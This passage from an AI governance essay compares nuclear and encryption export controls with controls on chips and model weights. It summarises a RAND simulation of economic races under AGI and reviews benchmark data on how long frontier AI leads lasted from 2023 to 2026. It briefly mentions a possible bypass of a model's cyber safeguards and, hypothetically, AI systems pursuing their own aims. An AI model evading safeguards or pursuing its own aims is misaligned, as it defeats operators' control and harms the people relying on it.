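After the war, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made state control permanent. It gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the United States and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb within a reasonable time. Existing owners of the material received compensation. The Act revoked patents on making bombs and bomb material. It also classified all information about making nuclear weapons or producing fissionable material as "restricted data", whoever had worked it out, unless the Commission released it. Lawyers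 call such information "born classified". Passing it on to injure the United States could carry the death penalty.

For a short time the American government also considered giving up its monopoly. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed in March 1946 that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and oversee all nuclear plants. Bernard Baruch, who took the plan to the United Nations that June, added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), the United States would have begun destroying its bombs only once the system was in place. The Soviet Union wanted disarmament first and controls afterwards, and the talks failed. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two powers distrusted each other and had conflicting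 interests around the world.

Soviet spies had meanwhile been taking information out of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. So the American monopoly lasted four years and did not produce a singleton. The United States had only a handful of bombs in 1946, and to exploit its lead fully it would have had to threaten or attack a country that had just been its ally.

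The U.S. government soon loosened its control at home, allowing companies to make money from fission with its permission. In 1954 Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act, which recognised peaceful as well as military uses and let private companies own reactors under licence. In 1964 it dropped its finding that the government must own all nuclear fuel in the country, though the regulators kept their powers, according to notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile.

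Control between countries was weaker. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites but does not own them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In work reviewed in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Summerscales names France, India and Pakistan as countries that received help with peaceful nuclear programs and later built weapons. According to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026), nine states had about 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026, and the United States and Russia held almost 86% of them.

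Governments therefore took fission away from private researchers almost completely, but no government kept a monopoly on it. Of the five possible endings for distributed control of AI, this history looks most like government takeover, followed by a long contest among a few states.

### Encryption: a control that held for decades and then collapsed

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War, nearly all its buyers were armed forces and governments, and American export law classed it as a munition. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) gives the fullest account of what followed. Whitfield Diffie co-invented public-key encryption and opposed the export controls, so the account comes partly from the side that won.

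Public-key encryption, which academics published in the 1970s, lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. Online shopping depends on it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, hoped for the kind of power over cryptography that the government had over atomic secrets. But the committee that studied the matter recommended only that researchers voluntarily show the NSA their papers. Breit had also relied on voluntary cooperation, but he asked for it in the month that France fell, when the war gave physicists a stronger reason to agree.

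Export controls were far more effective. Every foreign sale needed its own licence naming the final customer, and approval could take weeks or months. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and a separate version with stronger encryption for Americans would have been expensive and hard to connect with the foreign one. Most companies therefore sold weak encryption everywhere, which let the government limit encryption at home without asking Congress for a ban.

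The strength of a well-designed encryption system depends on the length of its key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A deal in 1992 made it easier to export products with keys of up to 40 bits. There are about a trillion 40-bit keys, which a personal computer of the time could try in a month or so. A 56-bit key takes about 65,000 (2<sup>16</sup>) times as much work to break.

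Around the same time, Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no experience in cryptography, wrote an email program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with keys far longer than the rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for over a year and then dropped the case. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read, and the government did not try to stop publication. Anyone abroad could buy the book and scan the program into a computer.

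The government also tried to make strong encryption that it could decrypt. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper system, which used 80-bit keys. Federal agencies would have held a copy of each key, split into two parts. The system became an official standard, but hardly anyone bought it.

The legal basis of the controls was doubtful too. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, claimed a free-speech right to publish his encryption code online, and won in a district court in 1996 and an appeals court in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the government relaxed its rules and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide.

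In 1996 the US government moved most encryption exports from the State Department's munitions regime to the Commerce Department. It then made it easier for companies to export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way of recovering keys, and dropped that condition in 1998. By then customers wanted 128-bit products. New rules in January 2000 ended the reliance on key length. Ordinary retail products needed only a single review, and programmers could post open-source code if they notified the government. The European Union abolished controls on encryption trade with its close partners that June, and the United States followed within weeks. It kept some restrictions on sales to foreign governments and on products for protecting large communications networks, the exports that matter most to intelligence agencies.

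Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the retreat. The internet created a huge demand for encryption. Open-source programmers were scattered around the world, so there was often no single manufacturer for the government to hold responsible. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, which wouldn't be secure enough unless companies could also sell secure products abroad. A bill to loosen the controls had also passed five House committees. Even so, Diffie and Landau judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Widespread encryption came much later than it otherwise would have, and a delay of that length in AI would matter a great deal.

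### Why control lasted longer for bombs, and where AI fits

Bomb material and encryption software differ in almost every way that could affect control. AI shares some features with each, and those features differ between its chips and its model weights.

| | Bomb material | Encryption software | AI chips | Weights of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None | Advanced chips and memory from a few factories | Many chips to train, fewer to run |
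| Visible plants | Large factories and reactors | None | Chip factories and large data centres, though single chips are easy to hide | Large data centres for training, nothing visible for a stored copy |
| Cost of making it | A national programme | One programmer's time | Very high | Very high |
| Commercial demand | Small at first | Enormous by the 1990s | Enormous | Enormous |
| Copying | Impossible | Almost free | Very difficult | Almost free |
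| American law | State ownership, later licences | Export licences, with a strong free-speech challenge | Export licences | Unsettled |

The two cases differ on every row, so we can't tell from the outcomes alone which difference mattered. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the early nuclear period is in some ways a single observation, because one large shock could have changed its course. They suggest studying how people made their decisions rather than relying on the result. It also helps to look at what changed within each history while other things stayed the same.

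In 1946 American planners thought uranium ore was rare enough to control. By the 1950s prospectors had found plenty of it, but bombs did not spread to private groups, because turning ore into bomb material still took large, expensive plants. Secrecy also failed. Soviet spies stole bomb secrets, and in 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* set out to publish an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government went to court to stop it, but dropped the case after another article on the subject appeared. Diffie and Landau are virtually certain that the government would have lost. Commercial demand loosened control of fission in 1954 without ending it. By contrast, encryption controls lasted while encryption was mainly military equipment, and collapsed once it became software that every business wanted and anyone could copy.

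Fission's need for a large physical plant was probably the most important difference between the two cases. Law and secrecy helped to control fission, but neither would have been enough without this physical requirement.

AI chips are the closest thing in AI to bomb material. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, according to Freethink's *Governing AGI*. But plutonium had few private buyers in 1946, while companies have already bought millions of AI chips and use them for purposes as varied as advertising and drug research. A government that wanted to control chips as tightly as plutonium would have to take them from some of the largest companies in the world, or at least supervise their use. Supervising only the largest data centres would be easier.

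Model weights are about as hard to make as bomb material but as easy to copy as PGP, so a government's best chance of controlling a model comes before its developer publishes them. A January 2025 Biden administration rule reflected this by covering the weights of some closed models but exempting published ones, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The free-speech argument is also less clear than it was for Bernstein. American courts might well treat weights differently from source code, because programmers read and discuss code, but nobody can read a file of several hundred billion numbers.

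The American government used its power over closed models in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible way to bypass their cyber safeguards (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *From PGP to Mythos* calls the episode the first real test of whether export controls can contain frontier AI. The government never had this much power over PGP, because no company could switch off everyone's copy.

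The next day the Chinese developer Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model and advertised that users anywhere could run it on their own hardware. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat this release, and others from Brazil and Japan, as responses to the order. The order can hardly have changed more than their timing and advertising, since developers can't train a large model overnight. But the alternatives were ready, as foreign encryption had been in the 1990s. The American government later reversed its ban on Fable 5. It had shown that it could stop an American company from supplying a model, but not that it could keep similar capabilities from foreigners for long.

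### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Many researchers think the comparison with nuclear weapons does more harm than good. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI, sets out their objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is digital and hard to detect, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. It also changes quickly and unpredictably, so rules written for current models may be unsuitable within a year.

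Hatz replies that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It gives researchers concepts for describing rivalry between states, and it shows that governments have seriously considered plans as radical as giving up a monopoly on the bomb. It is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy worked because of something AI lacks. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but not of copying nuclear institutions. Anyone proposing an international AI agency modelled on the nuclear one still has to say what its inspectors would count.

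The Business Times' opinion article *Who should own AI* gives the simplest version of the objection, that a state can restrict access to uranium but not to models. The article accepts that the comparison has some force for the most capable models, because of the harm they could do, and treats chips and data centres as a separate supply-chain issue. But a state can restrict access to chips and data centres, so anyone who takes the danger from frontier models seriously has a reason to control the hardware needed to train them, even if older models are already on millions of laptops.

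Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear weapons stop adding much strategic value once a state can survive an attack and strike back. China, with about 620 warheads, can deter the United States without matching its arsenal. Nobody has identified a similar point for AI, beyond which a rival's better models would no longer be a threat. This less obvious difference may matter more for whether distributed control lasts, because it gives a government that is behind a stronger reason to keep racing. It also makes the long coexistence of nine nuclear powers weaker evidence that several AI powers could live with an unequal balance.

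## A simulated race between two economies: when a lead closes and when it grows

Bostrom expects an early lead in AI to grow, while Hanson expects it to shrink. Each could be right under different conditions. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, the economist Tobias Sytsma tried to identify those conditions by modelling a race between two economies, a leader and a follower, in a world that already has AGI.

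Sytsma says a leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedback within the economy keeps widening its lead in productivity and income until the follower cannot feasibly restore the balance in time to matter. The lead may start small. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, the term covers only economic resources, not the power to dominate the world. Sytsma adds that such a lead can in principle be lost again.

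### A simplification with two gaps

A much simpler model than Sytsma's shows the main idea. Let *T* be the leader's advantage in technology and *D* its advantage in deployment, meaning how widely its economy uses AI. Each year they change at the rates

$T' = -aT + bD$

$D' = cT - dD$

The lead shrinks as the follower copies technology at rate *a* and catches up in deployment at rate *d*. But the leader learns from wider use how to improve its AI (*b*), and more businesses use the AI as it improves (*c*), so each advantage increases the other.

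Suppose the technology lead is held at 1. The deployment lead then settles at *c/d*, which can sustain a technology lead of *bc/(ad)*. If that is less than 1, the feedback replaces less of the technology lead than the follower takes away, and both leads shrink. So the lead closes if *ad* is greater than *bc*.

With *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.2, *c* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.4, *ad* is 0.12 and *bc* is 0.06, so the lead closes, quickly at first and then with a half-life of about 7 years. If *c* rises to 0.8 because businesses adopt better AI more eagerly, *bc* becomes 0.16, so the lead grows and eventually doubles about every 13 years, although the follower copies just as fast as before.

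### The full model

Sytsma tracks gaps in technology quality (*x*), deployment (*z*) and hardware (*h*), meaning the chips, data centres and energy that run AI. In some cases he adds a gap in ordinary capital per person (*κ*), such as factories and machines. Together these gaps produce a gap in income per person (*y*).

He measures each gap as a difference between logarithms. A gap of 0.41 means that the leader has 1.5 times what the follower has, and a gap of 4.6 means 100 times. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so 1.5 times becomes 2.25 times.

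The three main equations are

$\Delta x' = \phi + \lambda_x \Delta x + \beta \min(\Delta z, \Delta h)$

$\Delta z' = \xi + \rho \Delta x + \lambda_z \Delta z - \tau \max(\Delta z - \Delta h,\ 0)$

$\Delta h' = \psi + \mu \Delta y + \lambda_h \Delta h$

The first term in each equation is a temporary head start, which fades after a set number of months. The *λ* terms show how each gap changes by itself. A negative *λ* means the follower catches up, as *a* and *d* did in the simplified version, and a positive one means the gap adds to its own growth. Deployment improves technology through *β*, and technology increases deployment through *ρ*.

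An economy learns only from the AI it runs, so the technology equation uses the smaller of the deployment gap and the hardware gap. When the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware allows, *τ* slows it down. But hardware also adds another loop, because a richer leader can buy more of it, at a rate set by *μ*.

The income gap is

$\Delta y = \alpha \Delta\kappa + (1-\alpha)(\Delta x + \Delta z)$

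where *α*, capital's share of income, is 0.3. If hardware limits deployment, Δ*h* takes the place of Δ*z*. In the fast-capital cases, investment follows productivity at once, so the capital gap equals the sum of the other two and so does the income gap. In the slow cases, capital adjusts according to $\Delta\kappa' = \delta(\Delta y - \Delta\kappa)$, where *δ* is the yearly rate at which capital wears out. With the values Sytsma uses, half of that adjustment takes 8 to 14 years.

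This gives four cases, and the table shows the main condition for the lead to close in each.

| | Hardware does not limit deployment | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast capital** | $\lambda_x\lambda_z > \beta\rho$ | $\lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu) > \beta\mu$ |
| **Slow capital** | Same condition, but income responds later | Same condition as above, plus further limits on the combined feedback |

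In the first column, *λ<sub>x</sub>* + *λ<sub>z</sub>* must also be negative, so that on balance the gaps tend to shrink by themselves. In the second column, *λ<sub>x</sub>* + *λ<sub>h</sub>* + *μ* must be negative when capital is fast, and *τ* must be greater than *λ<sub>z</sub>*, which is always true for the values Sytsma tries. Slow capital delays the effect on income but cannot close a lead that the other feedbacks are widening.

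A hardware shortage can close a lead that would otherwise grow. In one of Sytsma's sample races, which he calls the stable gap, all three leads shrink by themselves at 0.15 a year, *β* is 0.2, *ρ* is 0.4 and *μ* is 0.05. With unlimited hardware, *βρ* would be 0.08, which exceeds the 0.0225 for the catch-up terms, so the lead would grow. With scarce hardware, the corresponding values are 0.01 and 0.015, so the lead closes. Its half-life is about 32 years, so a government watching for a decade could easily mistake it for a permanent lead.

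Scarce hardware can also protect the leader. If the leader's income pays for enough new data centres, and if it learns enough from running more AI, *βμ* exceeds the catch-up terms. The follower then can't afford the hardware it would need to raise its income. In a post also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma uses the Chinese developer DeepSeek to argue that efficient new models can close a gap in capability without closing the gaps in deployment and infrastructure. An economic lead can therefore grow even while open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

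### Results of 4,000 races

Sytsma did not know most of the values in his equations, so he used a Monte Carlo simulation, running the model 4,000 times with different values. He drew each value independently from a range in which all values were equally likely. He divided the runs among head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months and between fast and slow capital, and simulated 20 years of each race.

| Parameter | Range | Basis |
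|---|---|---|
| Technology gap's own growth or decay, *λ<sub>x</sub>* | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research becomes obsolete; estimates for automated AI research |
| Deployment gap's decay, *λ<sub>z</sub>* | −0.36 to −0.09 | Adoption of smartphones |
| Hardware gap's decay, *λ<sub>h</sub>* | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
| Learning from deployment, *β* | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
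| Technology's effect on deployment, *ρ* | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Income's effect on hardware, *μ* | 0.003 to 0.1 | From current cloud spending to wartime mobilisation |
| Strength of the hardware limit, *τ* | 0.1 to 0.9 | Deliberately wide |
| Productivity of AI relative to human labour, *η* | 1 to 16 | About four times the hours and up to four times the efficiency |
| Yearly wear on capital, *δ* | 0.07 to 0.12 | Standard economic estimates |
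| Yearly boost during the head start, *φ*, *ξ*, *ψ* | 0 to 1 | Deliberately wide |

The lead closed in about 21% of the races. In another 28%, it was on course to keep growing but had not reached 100-fold by year 20. In the remaining 51%, the leader's income passed 100 times the follower's, an outcome Sytsma calls DEA-100. Lowering the cutoff to 50 times adds only about one percentage point to that share.

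An advantage can count as "decisive" while it is still small. After 20 years, leaders in the middle group were on average only about 30% richer than followers. Their advantage is called decisive because it would keep growing under the simulation's equations, but many things could change before it became large.

In this model, a longer head start puts the leader further ahead, but the feedbacks determine whether the lead eventually closes. The lead reached 100-fold in 39% of races with a three-month head start and slow capital, and in 62% with a two-year head start and fast capital. The share of races in which the lead closed stayed near 20% throughout.

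Of the 2,024 races that reached 100-fold, 1,942 had a positive *λ<sub>x</sub>*, which Sytsma treats as an intelligence explosion, or runaway recursive self-improvement. These took about ten years on average, and the other 82 generally took longer. In 80 of those 82, the leader kept turning income into hardware. In the other two, the loop between deployment and technology was enough. Sytsma explains that this loop rarely works alone because growing deployment soon runs short of hardware.

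In the simulation, dominance was possible without an intelligence explosion, but rare. The ranges imply that about 1,500 of the 4,000 races had no intelligence explosion, and only 5% or 6% of those reached a 100-fold lead. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives similar timing, with feedback loops that don't need superintelligence taking five to 20 years rather than a few months.

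The 51% depends heavily on the range chosen for *λ<sub>x</sub>*, so it is not a forecast. That range makes the technology lead self-reinforcing in 62.5% of draws before the race begins. Sytsma based its upper limit on estimates that automated research might make AI software improve about four times as fast. He assumed that half of software progress matters for technology quality and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader. If only an eighth stayed with the leader, the upper limit would be about 0.26 and the share of self-reinforcing draws would fall to about 47%. Measurements of automated AI research may eventually narrow the range, but Sytsma had none from a world with AGI.

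### When the follower can still act

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do. He reran the races that had reached 100-fold, starting from the moment the leader became five times as rich, and changed some of the values for the rest of the 20 years.

One policy, full-stack denial, combines controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains and data centres. Its medium version cuts *β* and *μ* by 20%, raises *τ* by 40%, and lowers *λ<sub>x</sub>* by 0.04 and *λ<sub>h</sub>* by 0.02. The other, ecosystem containment, uses procurement rules and technical standards to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. Its medium version cuts *ρ* by 20% and *β* by 10%, and lowers *λ<sub>z</sub>* by 0.02. For both policies, the changes are half as large in the weak version and 1.5 times as large in the strong version.

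| Policy, starting at a fivefold gap | Strength | 100-fold gap avoided by year 20, with an intelligence explosion | 100-fold gap avoided by year 20, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Both policies mostly fail against an intelligence explosion because they leave the main cause in place. Even strong denial subtracts only 0.06 from a *λ<sub>x</sub>* that can be as high as 0.5. When the leader depends on hardware and deployment, denial weakens several parts of the loop at once and can close the lead. However, the last column is based on only about 80 races, and Sytsma chose the size of each policy's effect himself.

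Sytsma then varied how large the gap was when the follower started to act. With an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevented a 100-fold gap about 25% of the time if the follower acted early, but the success rate fell quickly if it started at a larger gap. Without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points, while the weak and medium versions became less effective the longer the follower waited.

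Compounding explains much of the benefit of acting early. The gap is measured as the logarithm of the lead, so it has to double about three and a half times to grow from a 1.5-fold lead to a 100-fold one, but only about one and a half times if the lead starts at fivefold. A policy that slows each doubling from four years to five would therefore delay the 100-fold mark by about three and a half years if it began at a 1.5-fold lead, and by about one and a half years if it began at a fivefold lead. Acting early also gives the policy more time to push the 100-fold mark past year 20, and Sytsma then counts that outcome as avoided even if the gap is still growing.

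Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than force. This fits the races with an intelligence explosion better than those without one. In the latter, strong denial succeeds three times as often as weak denial even at a fivefold gap. Apart from the effect of hardware shortages, his equations are linear, so a policy strong enough to close a small lead would eventually close a large one too, and the model has no point after which recovery is impossible. In practice, though, a follower could run out of money. If the gap were 100-fold, the populations were equal and the leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that spending.

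It may be even harder for the follower to carry out these policies at all. Full-stack denial resembles US controls on chips for China, but the United States is currently the leader. A follower would need some control over the leader's supply chain, as Europe has through ASML. In the simulation, the follower has this power without giving anything up for it, and the leader cannot retaliate.

### Testing the assumptions

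Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. Effective labour per person is 1 + *ηa*, where *a* is now the amount of AI labour per person, so more AI always means proportionately more labour. In an appendix, he replaces this with

$(1 + (\eta a)^{\epsilon})^{1/\epsilon}, \quad \epsilon = (\sigma - 1)/\sigma$

where *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily AI and people can replace each other. Perfect replacement means that *σ* is infinite. Sytsma finds that imperfect replacement changes how strongly a deployment gap affects income, but that it may strengthen or weaken the effect and doesn't necessarily prevent dominance.

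This reassurance applies when *σ* is above 1. Suppose a country increases its AI labour from the equivalent of 10 workers per person to 1,000. With perfect replacement, effective labour rises 91-fold, and with *σ* at 2 it rises about 61-fold. If *σ* is 0.5, it rises only about 10%, because the work that people still have to do limits the total. Further deployment would then add little to the income gap. A self-reinforcing lead in technology could still grow, since better technology in the model makes all labour, including human labour, more productive.

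The assumption that parameters stay constant is at least as important. In the two-gap example where the lead grows, the lead would stop growing if the follower's copying rate rose from 0.3 to 0.4. Sytsma acknowledges that the lead would level off at a finite size if catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened, which could happen because there would be more to copy. He also compares the effect of perfect replacement to AK growth models, in which returns to investment never diminish. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* points out that these models depend on an exact balance, and that even slightly diminishing returns eventually end runaway growth.

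But parameters could also change in the leader's favour. For example, better AI systems might generate more useful data and strengthen *β*. Catching up isn't guaranteed. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, industrial technology eventually reached the whole world, but Britain's income per person still went from about five times Mali's in 1800 to about 25 times Mali's now. That gap took two centuries to widen, though, so the claim of a 100-fold gap within 20 years is extraordinary.

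The model also leaves out loss of control. In it, every AI system does what its operators intend, so wider deployment always helps the country that deploys it. If systems were unreliable or pursued their own aims, the leading country might do better to deploy more slowly, and the race could end with neither government in charge.

The other large omission is trade. The model lets the follower catch up by copying but has no market in which the leader sells it AI. Such sales could raise the follower's income and spread the technology, or they could reduce the follower's incentive to develop its own AI.

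### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Trade is central to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative Forethought essay by Tom Davidson. When two economies grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes stay the same. AGI might let a country turn output into more workers, who produce still more output, and larger economies would then grow faster. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

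His illustration uses the equation

$Y(t) = Y_0/(1 - kY_0t)$

in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If one economy starts at 60 and another at 40, the larger reaches 240 by the time the smaller reaches 80. A lead of 1.5 to 1 has become 3 to 1, and it keeps widening without an attack or any stolen territory.

Trade makes it much harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the other three-quarters traded freely among themselves, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks AI could raise America's share that far, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

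The leading bloc would also have to stop others from copying its technology, which Davidson finds the most convincing objection. American companies would want to sell AI services to German factories, for example, because they already have the workers and machines. Robots would then be built in Germany, where the government could tax them and engineers could study them. A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to forbid many of its companies' most profitable sales. Davidson thinks this is most likely if a bloc extends its present chip controls to keep authoritarian countries behind, or if a small group seizes power.

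In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replies that human engineers would copy the leader's products too slowly. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster, engineers elsewhere would still need months to take a product apart, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson answers that those engineers would have AI too. They agree that a country with AI as good as the leader's could copy quickly, so the outcome depends largely on whether other countries get similar AI before the leader has built most of the world's new industry. Davidson expects that they will, and he thinks companies such as ASML and TSMC could demand a large share of the gains in return for their cooperation.

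The distinction matters for the RAND model because *λ<sub>x</sub>* combines how fast AI improves itself with how fast rivals copy the results, and governments might affect these separately. A leader that sells its best models abroad and one that keeps them secret could have the same research ability but very different values of *λ<sub>x</sub>*. Sytsma draws the value at random, though it may partly depend on such choices.

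Forethought also considers whether one company could outgrow everyone else. The company might get a temporary monopoly on the best AI, but it would still need factories and machines. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company began with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals caught up, it would need to double its capital every month to overtake the rest of the world. Davidson thought capital would more likely double about once a year just after AGI arrived, though he later decided that faster growth was more plausible by the time rivals caught up. The company would also need its government not to intervene.

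Even a country that outgrew the rest of the world might not be able to control it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute, wrote to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this, but replied that an economic lead as large as he had in mind would probably bring technology that could eventually disable a rival's nuclear forces. If he is right, distributed control could survive for some time after one country had won the economic race, and the most dangerous period might come when the leader was close to getting this technology and its rivals knew it.

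## How long AI leads lasted from 2023 to 2026

Whether a lead closed or grew in Sytsma's simulation depended mostly on values nobody has measured yet. The leads of real models are easier to measure. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and its competitors took 352 days to produce a better model. No model since has kept the lead for 100 days.

### How often the leading model changes

Those figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). The index combines Epoch's own test results with scores published by developers and benchmark creators, so it is partly self-reported. A model takes the lead if it outscores every earlier one. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took the lead in February 2024, and Epoch counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1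 led the longest, at 98 days.

GPT-4's lead was the closest thing to a shock in this period, and competitors caught up within a year. This is some evidence that distributed control is stable, but it is only one case, from a time when frontier models cost far less to train.

Some of the later changes of lead involved tiny differences in score. Epoch counts any increase in the score, and says several leads would have lasted moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was still ahead with 161.29 points, while Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 had 161.00. Each score is uncertain by several points, so it is unclear which model was better.

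The count also includes cases where a company overtook itself. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024 before o1 replaced it, and OpenAI stayed in front for 194 days in all. By Epoch's published scores, OpenAI led for another 161 days in 2025 with o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it in November. OpenAI retook the lead 23 days later and still held it when the count ended. A company's lead can therefore last half a year or more, even though a single model's lead lasts weeks. The company's lead matters more to whether one company will come to dominate.

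### How far behind the open-weight models are

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four months. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. To test significance, they resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. They counted the open-weight model as caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the samples.

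That rule is generous to open-weight models. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap of 8 points suggests the lag could be even longer, since that is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Epoch AI's previous estimate of the gap, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, or about 7 points on its index. That figure is not comparable with the newer one of 8 points because Epoch has since recalculated the index. About 7 points separated OpenAI's o3 from GPT-5 in the older version, and fewer than 3 do in the newer one. The increase from three months to four is too small to show that closed models' lead is growing, especially as the earlier average covers nearly three years and the newer one covers five months.

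Both estimates are probably too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers try harder to raise public scores. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks indicate. On one of Epoch's own tests, which uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind.

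According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A government that wanted to keep a frontier capability out of private hands would therefore have about a year or less before people could run a model with that capability on a good home computer.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

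Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the gap between the two countries resembles the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to roughly the end of 2025, the best Chinese model was on average seven months behind the best American one. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4. Under Epoch's rule that scores within one point of each other are equal, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was a little over five months behind when it came out in May 2026.

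The *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) makes the gap sound much smaller. It describes the gap as effectively closed because the best American model led by just 2.7% in March 2026. That figure is based on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and a model from ByteDance had 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026).

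Expressing the American lead as a percentage of a chess-style rating means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the lead would fall to 1.6%, though no votes had changed. Converting the 39-point lead into votes is more useful. By the standard chess formula, people would prefer Claude's answer to the Chinese model's about 56% of the time. In May 2023, GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026), so people would have preferred GPT-4's answer 85% of the time or more.

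Chinese models have caught up a great deal in ways that Arena voters notice. But when two models answer an everyday question well, a vote can't show which of them could finish a much harder job. Which company is ahead also depends on the measure. In March 2026 Stanford HAI listed Anthropic first on Arena and OpenAI fourth, while OpenAI had the top score on Epoch's index.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body that tests AI models, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's self-reported results put the model about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The two models in the table came out within a day or so of each other.

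| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Questions kept private |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 100% | No |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 96% | No |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 79% | Mostly |
| PortBench (software engineering) | 44% | 78% | Yes |

DeepSeek may have tuned its model to the public tests, but there are other possible explanations. A test on which both models score over 90% is too easy to show a meaningful difference between them. The American government also has an interest in the result, though CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance.

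Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The results fall between the two estimates on some tasks and close to CAISI's on others. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, some easy enough for a data analyst and some needing an expert. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as a leading model released five months earlier, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched leading models that were four months older.

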